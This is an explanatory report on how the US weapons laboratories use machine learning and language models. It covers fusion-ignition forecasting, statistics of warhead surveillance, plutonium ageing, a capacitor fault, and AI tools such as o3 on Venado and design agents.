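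A penalty reduces violations but does not rule them out. Developers can build some laws into the network's structure so that it cannot break them, but a prediction can obey every conservation law and still be wrong, for example if the assumed strength of the metal is wrong. The penalty also works best where quantities change smoothly. In a shock wave, density and pressure jump across a very thin front, and the rates of change in the equations become enormous. *Physics consistent machine learning framework for inverse modeling* (Serino, Bell and colleagues, 2024), a study from Los Alamos, concluded that whether learned models can accurately track shocks that interact with each other "remains a largely open question". This is a serious restriction because shocks are central to how explosives and metals behave in a warhead.

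The equations describe density, pressure and velocity, but the main instrument in many experiments is an X-ray camera, which measures none of these directly.

### Inferring material properties from radiographs

Each point in a radiograph, or X-ray image, depends on all the material along one line through the object, and scattered X-rays and noise degrade the image. In *Reconstructing Richtmyer-Meshkov instabilities from noisy radiographs* (2024), Los Alamos researchers trained a neural network to estimate the density inside an object from a series of such images, and encouraged its estimates to follow the equations of motion. They listed several sources of error besides noise, including variation in the X-ray beam and mistakes in the model of how the image forms.

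Bell, Serino and colleagues (2025), in *Learning robust parameter inference and density reconstruction in flyer plate impact experiments*, used a network to estimate a material's properties from radiographs. They then ran an ordinary simulation code with those estimates to calculate the density. Because the code solves the equations of motion, the reconstructed density obeys them.

Their test case was a steel plate striking a block of porous aluminium, modelled on an experiment at Sandia in 1974. They drew 10,000 random sets of aluminium properties and simulated each at impact speeds of 0.5, 1 and 5 kilometres a second. They then generated artificial radiographs with realistic blur and noise. The network had to recover nine properties, some describing how the solid metal responds to a shock and others how the pores collapse.

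Before turning to radiographs, the team gave the network the exact density and tested which experiments contained enough information. With the fast impact alone, the correlation between the true and inferred values of the pressure that closes the pores completely was only 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. A sequence of seven snapshots raised it only to 0.05. Both correlations were low because a fast impact leaves the metal either fully crushed or almost untouched, so no image shows it partly crushed. When the team added the slow impact, the correlation rose to almost 1.

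Although no real experiment took place, the result shows that one slower shot would have helped, while more pictures of the same fast impact would not. A laboratory can make this kind of comparison before spending money on hardware.

Noise in the radiographs then removed some of the information gained from the two impacts. The correlation for a parameter describing how the pores collapse fell from 0.93 with clean radiographs to 0.19 with noisy ones. The noise also hid a second shock wave, which followed the first and held evidence about the solid metal. The correlation for the speed of sound in the metal, for instance, was only 0.47.

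The network's average error in that sound speed was still only 0.2 per cent, but the training values covered a range just 1 per cent wide, so always guessing the middle would have given an average error of about 0.24 per cent. The network had learned little beyond what the researchers had already put in. A small percentage error can mislead readers who don't know how uncertain the property was to begin with.

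The network gives a range for each property. Overall, about half of the "50 per cent" ranges contained the true value, as they should. The ranges for individual properties were less reliable. For the starting density of the porous metal, the 50 per cent ranges contained the true value only about 30 per cent of the time.

Bell and colleagues also tested the method on conditions absent from its training. When they made the noise about five times stronger, the errors in the reconstructed density roughly doubled. In another test, they generated the images using a different equation of state from the one the network was trained on. The reconstruction was closer to the true density than any of the 8,000 training examples, but many of the inferred properties fell partly or wholly outside the training range. The researchers took this as a sign that the network might capture some unfamiliar physics.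 The properties may instead have acted as adjustable numbers that compensated for the wrong equation. In that case, the density would be trustworthy for that experiment, but the properties might not apply to a different one.

A year later, Los Alamos featured the work in its *Laboratory Directed Research & Development Quarterly Highlights* (2026), alongside DarkStar, a Livermore project on shock waves and explosives. Other programmes can now reuse DarkStar's surrogate methods. The radiograph study used only simulated data, and Bell and colleagues left real experiments for future work.

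### The calibration equation

The test with the wrong equation of state illustrates a general problem in calibration. Statisticians often write the relation between an experiment and a simulation as:

observation = simulation(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions that the experimenter sets or knows, such as an impact speed, and θ (theta) stands for inputs whose true values nobody knows exactly, such as the strength of a metal. The discrepancy is the error that would remain even with the correct θ, because the code's equations are incomplete or its cells too coarse. It depends on x, since a code can be accurate in some conditions and poor in others. The noise is measurement error, which changes each time someone repeats the experiment.

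Calibration is meant to find θ, which is difficult because an observation gives only the sum of the three terms. In the previous section's car example, the simulated stopping distance was kv², where v is the speed and k corresponds to θ. The true distance was 0.2v + 0.006v², so the correct k is 0.006 and the discrepancy is the missing reaction distance, 0.2v. At 50 km/h the car stops in 25 metres, which fits either k = 0.006 with a discrepancy of 10 metres or k = 0.01 with no discrepancy.

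A second measurement alone does not determine k. At 100 km/h the car stops in 80 metres, which fits k = 0.006 with a discrepancy of 20 metres, or k = 0.01 with a discrepancy of −20 metres. If the discrepancy can take any form, both values remain possible, and more data of the same sort may not rule either out. But if the analyst knows from the physics that the discrepancy must be proportional to speed, only k = 0.006 fits both measurements.

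A machine-learning surrogate can replace the simulation term in this equation, so that analysts can try a vast number of values for θ. A flexible model can also learn the discrepancy from the gaps between simulation and experiment. That may improve predictions close to past experiments, but a flexible model can fit almost any gap, including one caused by a wrong θ, and the analyst could then miss the error. Designers faced the same problem, with far fewer adjustable numbers, when they set the four "knobs" to match underground tests.

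### The forecast of fusion ignition

Laser fusion is the best public test of these methods because scientists can forecast a result and then run the full experiment. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder. The resulting X-rays crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse. The laboratory defines ignition as fusion that releases more energy than the lasers delivered to the target.

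These implosions are hard to simulate. Nearly all of the fuel's compression takes place in warm dense matter, a state between an ordinary solid and a hot plasma. Theoretical predictions for this state have become reasonably reliable only in the past 15 years, according to *Roadmap for warm dense matter physics* (Vorberger, Graziani and colleagues, 2025). Small defects in the capsule or unevenness in the X-rays can also ruin a shot. In August 2021 the facility produced a record 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from about 1.9 megajoules of laser energy, but repeat attempts showed that the design was extremely sensitive to such flaws.

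A Livermore team used those disappointing repeats as data. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues described the method at an International Atomic Energy Agency workshop in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction* (2023). They began with about 30,000 simulations of a capsule, varying eight inputs that represented flaws such as uneven X-rays or capsule material mixing into the fuel. They then trained a neural network on the results as a surrogate for the simulations, so that it could predict measurable quantities for any set of flaws, including the number of neutrons, the temperature and the timing.

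The team then worked backwards from each past shot to the flaws that could have produced its measurements. Their algorithm tries many combinations of flaws and returns more often to those that match the measurements well, so the combinations it visits most are the most plausible. This takes about a million evaluations, far too many for the simulation code. By the formula above, a surrogate trained on 30,000 runs can reduce the computation for one such analysis by a factor of at most 33, but the team could reuse it for every shot.

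Combining the shots gave a statistical picture of how the flaws vary from shot to shot. In the calibration equation, the adjustable inputs accounted for much of the mismatch between the code and reality. Because each input has a physical meaning, the team could examine how the same flaws would affect a different capsule, which a simple average of past energy yields would not have allowed. However, if the code is wrong in some other way, the inferred flaws may be compensating for that error. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* also lists experts' prior beliefs among the ingredients of its forecasts.

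In late 2022, Livermore's designers had a more powerful laser, which delivered 2.05 megajoules, and a slightly thicker capsule. The forecasters might have had only two weeks to assess a new design, too little time to run another 30,000 simulations. So they ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and used the results to adjust the existing surrogate, a technique called transfer learning. They then fed the flaws inferred from earlier shots into the adjusted surrogate, which produced a range of possible energy yields. The share of that range above the laser energy was the probability of ignition.

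Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* reports that the team put the chance of ignition at 50.2 per cent and showed its results to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility produced 3.15 megajoules and achieved ignition for the first time. The yield was towards the upper end of the central range that the team had considered 50 per cent likely.

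Published versions of the forecast differ. Kustowski and colleagues put the probability for the December shot at 48 per cent, close to the laboratory's figure, and a talk notice, Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, also describes a forecast of around 50 per cent a week before the shot. For the August 2021 design, Kustowski and colleagues give 7 per cent and the laboratory 17.3. Estimates for unlikely outcomes evidently depended more on the version of the model. The team's 2025 study in Science put the probability for the December shot at 74 per cent, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, possibly because the model had been revised. The figure of about 50 per cent is still the fair test of foresight, because the laboratory's leaders saw it before they knew the result.

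A single success after a 50 per cent forecast is modest evidence. If a sceptic had given the shot a 25 per cent chance, its success would have shifted the odds towards the 50 per cent forecast by only a factor of two. Kelli Humbird, a physicist on the team, told the laboratory's writers that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". The new design was also close to what had already been tested. The laser energy was only about 8 per cent higher than before, and the first shot at the higher energy had already produced more than a megajoule.

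Kustowski and colleagues applied the method to the experiments that followed the ignition shot and wrote that these "begin to form a validation set". They reported that further shots at the higher laser energy agreed with the predictions. These results are better support than the ignition shot alone, but such evidence accumulates slowly because the facility fires only about ten full-scale fusion shots a year.

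Livermore presents the forecast as a reason for confidence in using the same methods for stockpile stewardship. The forecast is good evidence that a surrogate, a physics code and a few experiments can together predict better than the code alone. But the forecasters had repeated full-scale shots of nearly the same design to learn from, which showed them how real capsules vary, and they could check their prediction within days. Scientists can do this for individual warhead parts, in hydrotests and flight tests, but for the complete nuclear explosion they have only the old test records.

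## Could machine learning find a fault before it spreads?

No public record shows machine learning finding a real fault in the US stockpile. It is most likely to find faults that develop gradually and leave traces in measurements technicians already take. It is less likely to find rare or sudden faults, because the weapons laboratories open only a few warheads a year and many parts show no sign of trouble until they fail.

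### From an inspection to a forecast

In NNSA's 2023 AI strategy, Ahrens and colleagues proposed comparing surveillance data with a "digital twin", a simulation of a particular part or weapon that analysts update with that item's records. The Department of Energy also lists digital twins of existing weapons among NNSA's uses of AI, and says they are meant to predict ageing and performance problems. Neither document explains the procedure step by step, but an example with invented numbers shows what it would involve.

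Suppose a rubber seal must press on its housing with a force of at least 50 newtons. It pressed with 100 when new, and seals of this kind normally lose 1 newton a year. The twin uses the seal's batch, age and storage temperature to predict a force of 80 newtons at 20 years, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 3. Technicians open the warhead and measure 71. The gap is three times the typical error, so the software flags the seal. Ordinary variation produces a gap that large in about one measurement in 370, so a laboratory that takes thousands of measurements will also flag some healthy parts.

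The next task is to propose a cause. An analyst can run the twin with a bad batch of rubber, a hotter storeroom or a corrosive gas from a neighbouring plastic, and see which best reproduces the measurements. A machine-learning model trained on many such runs could rank the possible causes in seconds, but only those that somebody had thought to simulate. Ahrens and colleagues also hoped that AI models trained on classified documents would help identify causes and so reduce the work of reporting significant findings.

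Analysts then have to project the effect forward. If the seal has lost force steadily since it was new, it is losing 1.45 newtons a year and will reach 50 newtons in about 14 years. If it aged normally until year 15 and something then went wrong, it has been losing 2.8 newtons a year and will reach 50 in seven and a half years. A single measurement fits both histories, so engineers also need to measure seals from the same batch at other ages, or the same seal again later. Without those measurements, they cannot tell how quickly the confidence ratio, the margin divided by its uncertainty, is falling.

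Repeat measurements are hard to get because technicians have to take the weapon apart and many tests destroy the part. Ahrens and colleagues reported that the laboratories were developing ways to monitor parts in place. If these methods work, analysts would have a running record of many warheads instead of one-time measurements of a few, which might help early detection more than any improvement in the software.

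### How much eleven warheads can reveal

In the early 2000s, technicians drew 11 warheads of each type at random every year, according to Sandia Lab News' *Stockpile surveillance program overview*. Eight usually went to a test laboratory, and at least three went on flight tests. If a share p of the warheads has a fault, the chance that a sample of n warheads contains at least one faulty one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

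If 10 per cent of the warheads have a fault, the chance that one year's sample of 11 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69 per cent. If 1 per cent have the fault, the chance is only about 10 per cent.

| Share of warheads with the fault | Chance after 1 year (11 opened) | After 2 years (22) | After 5 years (55) | Time to reach 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 69% | 90% | Over 99% | 2 years |
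| 5 per cent | 43% | 68% | 94% | About 4 years |
| 1 per cent | 10% | 20% | 42% | About 21 years |

Bill Norris, who ran Sandia's surveillance group, told the newsletter that a fault in a tenth of the weapons had a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the sample every two years. *The Transition of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Towards Nuclear-Zero* (Fernandez, 2011), written by another member of Sandia's staff, describes a similar standard, under which the programme should find such a fault in under three years. Fernandez calls this approach inefficient and quotes a 2009 warning from JASON that surveillance was "becoming inadequate".

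Faults in the nuclear parts are less likely to be found. According to a workshop summary from the Union of Concerned Scientists (2006), an American advocacy group, technicians destructively took apart the nuclear components of only one weapon of each type a year. If they chose it at random, they would need 22 years to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a fault that affected 10 per cent of the weapons and that only this procedure could reveal. The summary adds that engineers can test the non-nuclear parts of a warhead as fully as they could before the testing moratorium.

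Machine learning could help choose which warheads to open, though it cannot change the chance that a random sample contains a faulty one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of the warheads of one type are faulty and that all of them come from a batch that makes up a tenth of the total, so one warhead in ten in that batch is faulty. If a model identified the batch from factory and storage records, and technicians drew all 11 warheads from it, the chance of finding the fault in a year would rise from 10 per cent to 69 per cent. If the model picked the wrong batch, the chance would fall to zero, so a laboratory using such a model would be wise to keep drawing part of its sample at random.

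### Faults that give no warning

A model can also use measurements of working parts to predict failures in warheads that nobody has opened. This works only if the fault gradually changes something that technicians measure. *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items*, a paper by Sandia engineers, examines the problem in devices such as car airbags, which sit unused for years and then have to work once.

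The engineers showed that trend data can reduce the number of tests needed. If technicians record only whether each item works, they have to test 50 out of 500 without a failure to be 60 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent are defective. If they measure how well each item performs, as few as five measurements can be enough for 90 per cent confidence, but only if performance is typically far above the requirement and varies from item to item in a regular way.

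Many faults appear without a gradual decline that could be measured beforehand. A contaminated part may fail outright while the parts around it work, and measuring those parts more precisely would not reveal the fault. Ageing can also cause sudden failure. In stress voiding, tiny gaps grow in the metal track of an electronic circuit, but the track carries current normally until a gap cuts it. The Sandia engineers wrote that in some classes of complex one-shot systems, outright defects "overwhelmingly predominate" over a shortage of margin. They added that age-related problems also appear more often as sudden failures than as a measured decline.

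But whether a fault seems sudden can depend on what people measure. A test of whether current flows won't reveal the gaps growing in a circuit, but a sufficiently detailed scan might. Engineers cannot measure everything about thousands of parts, so they choose a few quantities and may choose the wrong ones. The best argument for machine learning in surveillance is that a program can search whole images for changes nobody specified in advance.

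Sandia National Laboratories described work in this direction in 2019. Its researchers were using three-dimensional X-ray scans to simulate parts as manufactured, flaws included. They wanted to judge each part individually instead of accepting a whole batch based on a sample, and to track how each numbered unit aged. This would address a gap Fernandez had identified, that simulation rarely reveals manufacturing defects.

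Old warheads are harder to track because nobody scanned their parts in this way when they were new. Sandia Lab News reported that some of the original designers kept their reasoning in personal notebooks, and a whole department was putting old test results into a database. Test equipment has also changed over the decades, so a model may treat a difference between two instruments as a change in the part. Analysts therefore need calibration records as well as the measurements.

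### False alarms and the missing faulty parts

Software can examine every item on a production line or every image in an archive, which avoids the problem of small samples, but false alarms then become a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program screens 2,000 parts, of which 10 are faulty. It catches 95 per cent of the faulty parts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound ones. It will find about 10 real faults (0.95 × 10) and raise about 40 false alarms (0.02 × 1,990), so about four out of five flags will be wrong.

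On a production line, this may be worthwhile, since technicians re-examine only 50 parts instead of 2,000. But if the parts are inside deployed warheads, each flag could mean bringing a weapon back and opening it. A second test with the same error rates would narrow the 50 flagged parts to about nine real faults and one false alarm, but only if it fails for different reasons from the first. Another program trained on the same images would probably flag the same harmless scratches, whereas an electrical test would not.

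The catch rate is hard to measure because testers need parts that they know to be faulty. If a program catches all ten of the faulty parts available, its true catch rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, since a program with that rate would catch all ten about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 99 per cent of faulty parts, testers would need to try it on 299 of them without a miss.

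Sandia National Laboratories' *AI's eyes to help with component inspections* describes a tool for inspecting new ceramic parts. Process engineer Jesse Adamczyk says inspectors now search for tiny defects through a microscope and need one to two years of training. The new system takes optical images of the surface and acoustic images of the interior. Software then compares small patches of each image with patterns from earlier parts and highlights anything unusual for an operator. The system was due to start work by early autumn 2026.

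In *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026), Adamczyk says that manual inspection in industry is about 80 per cent effective. The Sandia team aims to catch more than 99 per cent of defects and to cut inspection from about an hour per part to minutes. Chips and cracks are common enough to supply training examples, but some other defects appear in at most one part in a thousand. To get test cases, the team sometimes hits a part with a hammer or marks it. This is a sensible start, but a hammer crack may look quite different from an impurity that entered the ceramic before it reached the factory.

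Operators make the final decision, and Adamczyk expects them to catch defects the software misses. But the software puts the most suspicious images first so that an operator can decide quickly. If operators get used to passing a part when its top-ranked image looks harmless, they will rarely see the faults the software ranked low.

This tool is meant to keep faulty parts out of the stockpile, but its targets are not measured results. There is less public evidence on surveillance itself. *Assessment of Data-Management Infrastructure Needs for Production Use of Advanced Machine Learning* (Allan, Oldfield and colleagues, 2023) examined nine representative projects from the three weapons laboratories. Their subjects included radiographs, fusion, climate data and wildfires, but none used surveillance data to look for faults in warheads. The paper listed surveillance among future needs.

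Classified work may have gone further. The laboratories could test the idea on their own archives. They could train a model on surveillance records up to, say, 2005, then count how many of the significant findings opened later it would have flagged and how many false alarms it would have raised. If they have done this, they have not published the result.

### Plutonium ageing

Plutonium should be well suited to prediction because it ages gradually and scientists have studied it for decades. As its nuclei decay, they knock neighbouring atoms out of place. Some of these atoms later move back, a process called annealing. The key measure for a warhead is pit lifetime, which JASON defines as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin. That point differs between weapon types because one design may tolerate a change in the metal that another cannot.

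JASON's first major review, in 2006, found that most pits had "credible lifetimes of at least 100 years", according to Secrecy News' *New from JASON*. In 2018 a Senate committee asked for a new assessment. The request was too broad for one summer's work, so JASON began with a short letter in 2019 on what scientists had learned since 2006. In it, JASON urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible" while research on ageing continued, according to Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex*. The two recommendations are compatible because a country may want to be able to make pits before it knows whether it will need new ones.

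NNSA began a ten-year research plan in 2021, after scientists had started to see ageing effects in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in artificially aged samples. JASON's March 2026 review of the plan's first five years found no reason to doubt present performance and concluded that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly".

The laboratories plan to update their assessments in fiscal year 2030, but the best evidence for checking them may not be available by then. JASON wants NNSA to speed up Scorpius, a machine that will take X-ray images of subcritical experiments, but construction of its facility is late. JASON asked for the first experiments there before fiscal year 2030 if possible, and no later than 2035. Until those experiments begin, forecasts for pits older than any now in the stockpile depend heavily on theory and artificially aged samples. Faster ageing leaves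 less time for annealing, so those samples may not match naturally aged plutonium.

JASON's warning about statistical analyses of old data applies to machine learning too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts check 20 properties of plutonium that do not change with age. If each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to change through luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A machine-learning program that searches thousands of combinations will find many more false patterns. Old and new pits may also differ in how they were made, and a program could mistake that difference for ageing. JASON's remedy is outside review and models based on a scientific understanding of ageing.

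### The dispute over new pits

The two-page JASON summary was marked unclassified, but in July 2026 NNSA sent it to Nuclear Watch New Mexico and the Union of Concerned Scientists with every line of the findings blacked out. The groups had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, and NNSA cited an exemption that protects internal government deliberations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) notes that the summaries of JASON's two earlier studies had been public. Dylan Spaulding, a scientist at the Union, asked whether NNSA was suppressing analysis that conflicted with its plans. NNSA released the text on 7 August, according to SRS Watch (2026), a group that monitors the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina.

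In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Spaulding took JASON's findings to mean that plutonium ageing "doesn't pose a risk to the integrity" of the existing stockpile, and argued that the new pits are really for new warheads. His claim about ageing is stronger than JASON's conclusion, which concerned present performance and left future performance open. In October, Spaulding and Asplund's *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (2026) made the more careful point that the findings were consistent with earlier assessments.

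NNSA does not accept that the study weakens its case, according to Fretwell's *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (2026). JASON did recommend establishing pit production, which "may be needed to provide options" if ageing causes problems later, as the Arms Control Association noted in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*. But JASON did not endorse any particular rate of production in its summary. NNSA wants the capacity to make 80 pits a year as close to 2030 as possible, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. It has budgeted $23.5 billion for the main building of the Savannah River pit plant alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

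Much of the disagreement is about how quickly to replace pits. Replacing those in all of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the stockpile would take about 46 years at 80 a year, so NNSA cannot wait for a widespread fault to appear before it builds a factory. But if most pits last at least a century, those made in the 1980s have more than 50 years left, and NNSA could start slowly and replace the most sensitive types first. A reliable forecast of pit lifetimes for each type would show how quickly ageing requires NNSA to act. The number of pits the United States needs for new warheads would still depend on military policy.

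### The capacitors that passed every early test

Ordinary testing caught a fault in much cheaper parts before they entered the stockpile. In 2019 NNSA disclosed a problem with some commercial capacitors, small components that store electric charge. It had chosen them for the B61-12 bomb and for Alteration 370, an upgrade of the W88 submarine-missile warhead.

Verdon (2019), then head of NNSA's weapons programmes, explained the discovery to Congress in *Status of the B61-12 Life Extension and W88 Alteration 370 Programs*. The capacitors had worked in every test of components, large assemblies and complete weapons, including flight tests. To find out whether they would also last the required 20 to 30 years, engineers exposed samples to higher voltages than they would meet in use, and to heat and mechanical stress. Some did not meet the reliability requirement, although tests about three years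 earlier had suggested that they would.

The original capacitors cost about $5 each and their replacements about $75, but the delay was far more expensive. In the transcript that the House Armed Services Committee (2020) published under the same title, Verdon estimated the extra cost at $600 million to $700 million for the B61-12 and $120 million to $150 million for the W88, with both programmes running 18 to 20 months late. NNSA hoped to cover the cost partly by simplifying the designs of two other warheads. Both delayed weapons had reached first production by April 2022, according to testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

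Verdon said the main cause was that NNSA had underestimated how much capacitors from the same supplier could vary between production lots. NNSA had also come to rely more on outside suppliers, which provided about 70 per cent of such components by 2019, up from 30 per cent during the Cold War. If NNSA had installed the capacitors, the same weakness could have appeared years later in both bombs and submarine warheads.

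Machine learning might have helped if the poor lots had measurably differed from good ones at the start, for instance by leaking slightly more current. A program that compared lots could have flagged the unusual ones for early stress tests. But it could not have identified which differences shortened a capacitor's life until some capacitors had failed, and none had failed in the ordinary tests. NNSA has not published the measurements, so outsiders cannot check whether there was a detectable difference.

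A better sampling plan could have achieved much of the same result without AI. In an invented example, capacitors arrive in ten lots, two of which will age badly. Engineers who stress-test 50 capacitors from one randomly chosen lot have only a 20 per cent chance of testing a bad lot. If they test five from each lot instead, they still use 50 capacitors but always test both bad lots. NNSA's remedy was similar. Verdon told the committee that the agency had changed how it buys commercial parts and would test them more rigorously and earlier.

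## What are the weapons laboratories doing with language models and AI agents?

The three weapons laboratories use language models to search documents, set up simulations and propose designs, and have begun to let AI agents run some of this work. Most public accounts describe what the tools are for but not how well they perform. The best-documented project is a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide, but the claims about how much time and money AI saved on it are hard to check.

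A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. With further training, it can answer questions and write computer code. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps with mathematics and science. An agent is a language model connected to other software, so it can run a program, read the result and choose what to run next. Surrogate models give a few numbers for a fixed set of inputs, but a language model will respond to almost any question, including questions its training data doesn't cover.

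### OpenAI's model on Venado

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that the three laboratories share. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) listed mostly civilian uses, such as research on disease and energy, but also covered the laboratories' work on nuclear security. For that work OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases", though it gave no criteria for the review, and advice from its own researchers with security clearances.

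In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, the numbers it had learned in training. Joshua Keating described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026 after he visited the laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August 2025 the Venado supercomputer was running o3 on a classified network. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories can type questions to o3 from their desktop computers. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but the laboratories do not appear to have publicly named a replacement for o3 on Venado.

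Los Alamos listed plutonium ageing among the subjects it planned to study on Venado. The computer also runs simulations and other machine-learning programs, so it is unclear how much of that research involves o3. Nobody has publicly credited the model with a finding about plutonium. o3 could plausibly help by comparing decades of measurement reports or writing code to analyse them, but it could not supply the missing measurements of plutonium older than any in the stockpile.

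The scientists who spoke to Vox were enthusiastic. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". He described giving a simulated weapon "the disease that we want" and exploding it in a thousand different ways. A laboratory could study the effects of a weakness this way, but a physics code would have to do the calculation. A language model could at most prepare the inputs and help sort the results. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hoped that AI would help find explosives less likely to go off when dropped and parts that are easier to make. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run the laboratory's particle accelerator, called it "just more math". None of them gave Vox measurements comparing work done with and without the model.

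Moving Venado to the classified network cut off several unclassified projects. Los Alamos is due to get two more machines, Mission and Vision, which will run simulations and AI agents. NNSA (2026) expects to have them fully deployed in 2027 and 2028.

### Assistants for classified documents

Los Alamos holds millions of weapons documents dating back to the Manhattan Project. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, a tool that uses AI to make these classified documents searchable. A keyword search for "cracking" misses a report that uses the word "crazing" instead. AI search tools commonly avoid this problem by converting each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finding the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An engineer investigating a significant finding could use such a tool to learn whether anyone had seen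 the same anomaly 40 years earlier.

Besides tools that search documents, the laboratories want models trained on them. Such a model may learn the field's vocabulary and methods, but unlike a search tool, it cannot reliably show the engineer the page an answer came from. Si Hammond, a programme director, told Sandia Lab News that NNSA would need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models" on its classified data.

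As a step in that direction, the three laboratories built a prototype called Chandler, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025). They used federated learning, which trains one model on data held in several places. In the usual method, each site trains its own copy on its own data and sends back only the changed weights. A central program averages them, giving more influence to sites with more data, and returns the result for another round. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sites hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the documents, and that one weight comes back from them as 0.30, 0.36 and 0.60. The new shared value is:

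0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.378

The program does the same for every weight in the model, and no document leaves its site. But a trained model can sometimes reproduce fragments of its training text, so if the documents are secret, the laboratories have to guard the model as closely as they guard the documents.

Sandia also has a general chat tool. More than 10,000 people, nearly everyone there with a dedicated computer, have used it at least once, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*. That figure reflects how many people have access and doesn't measure how useful the tool is. The tool does not learn from earlier questions, so an engineer's correction does not carry over to the next user.

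### Engineering tools and simulation agents

A new warhead part needs a detailed digital description before a factory can make it. Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence* describes four AI tools that Sandia engineers plan to develop over a couple of years. One is meant to catch formatting errors and missing values in these descriptions, and another to flag sensitive information before the normal classification review. The other two would turn written requirements into computer models of a system and look for problems in existing models. Catherine Appleby, one of the engineers, said that tracking parts from requirements to testing would be useful for surveillance. Such tracking might have helped with the B61-12's capacitors by making it easier to see which production lot each part came from. Sandia has not reported how many errors the tools catch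 or how many false alarms they raise.

Livermore has demonstrated agents that do more of the work themselves. Researchers further trained a language model on the internal manuals for MARBL, one of the laboratory's simulation codes. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the system then took a designer's hand-drawn sketch of a fusion capsule and a request in ordinary English, wrote the complete input for the code, and ran thousands of simulations to find a new design. One agent generates designs and another manages the computing jobs, according to R&D World. Jon Belof's team hopes that designers will eventually be able to explore many ideas at once instead of many variations on one. The demonstration shows that an agent can operate a complicated code, but it would take an experiment to find out whether the capsule works better than one designed by a person.

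Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes other agents that build, troubleshoot and speed up scientific software, with people guiding them and checking the results. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's undersecretary for science, said that the department was already deploying agents across its laboratories and working towards a wider network of them (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*). Most of the department's 17 laboratories do not design weapons.

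### The Genesis Mission and Aires Tide

The Genesis Mission is a government programme to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, experimental facilities, data and AI systems. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*. The order committed no money, according to AIP's FYI, a science-policy news service, but a law signed in July 2025 had given NNSA $115 million for AI. The department announced $320 million for the first projects in December 2025. By July 2026 it was a $5 billion programme in which Los Alamos and Sandia led 13 projects, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath (2026) in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*. NNSA's administrator also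 wants to use the programme for weapons. Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, lists better warhead designs, new materials and faster production among its purposes.

Aires Tide, NNSA's first demonstration for Genesis, is an 11-foot cone with sensors to measure the heat and vibration a warhead would meet on the way to its target. Engineers could use those measurements to validate their simulations, and cheaper vehicles would let them collect more. Surveillance flights have a different purpose, which is to test rebuilt warheads from the stockpile.

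In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained how engineers and the AI divided the work. Engineers connected an AI system to their simulation software and gave it a goal, such as holding the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat. The AI proposed structures, simulated them, compared the results and offered a range of options. Livermore's El Capitan calculated the heat flow and vibration. The AI also helped decide the vehicle's internal shape and where to put sensors and power connections. SIGNAL Media lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the tools, presumably o3 on Venado. People set the requirements, chose among the options, and built and flew the vehicles.

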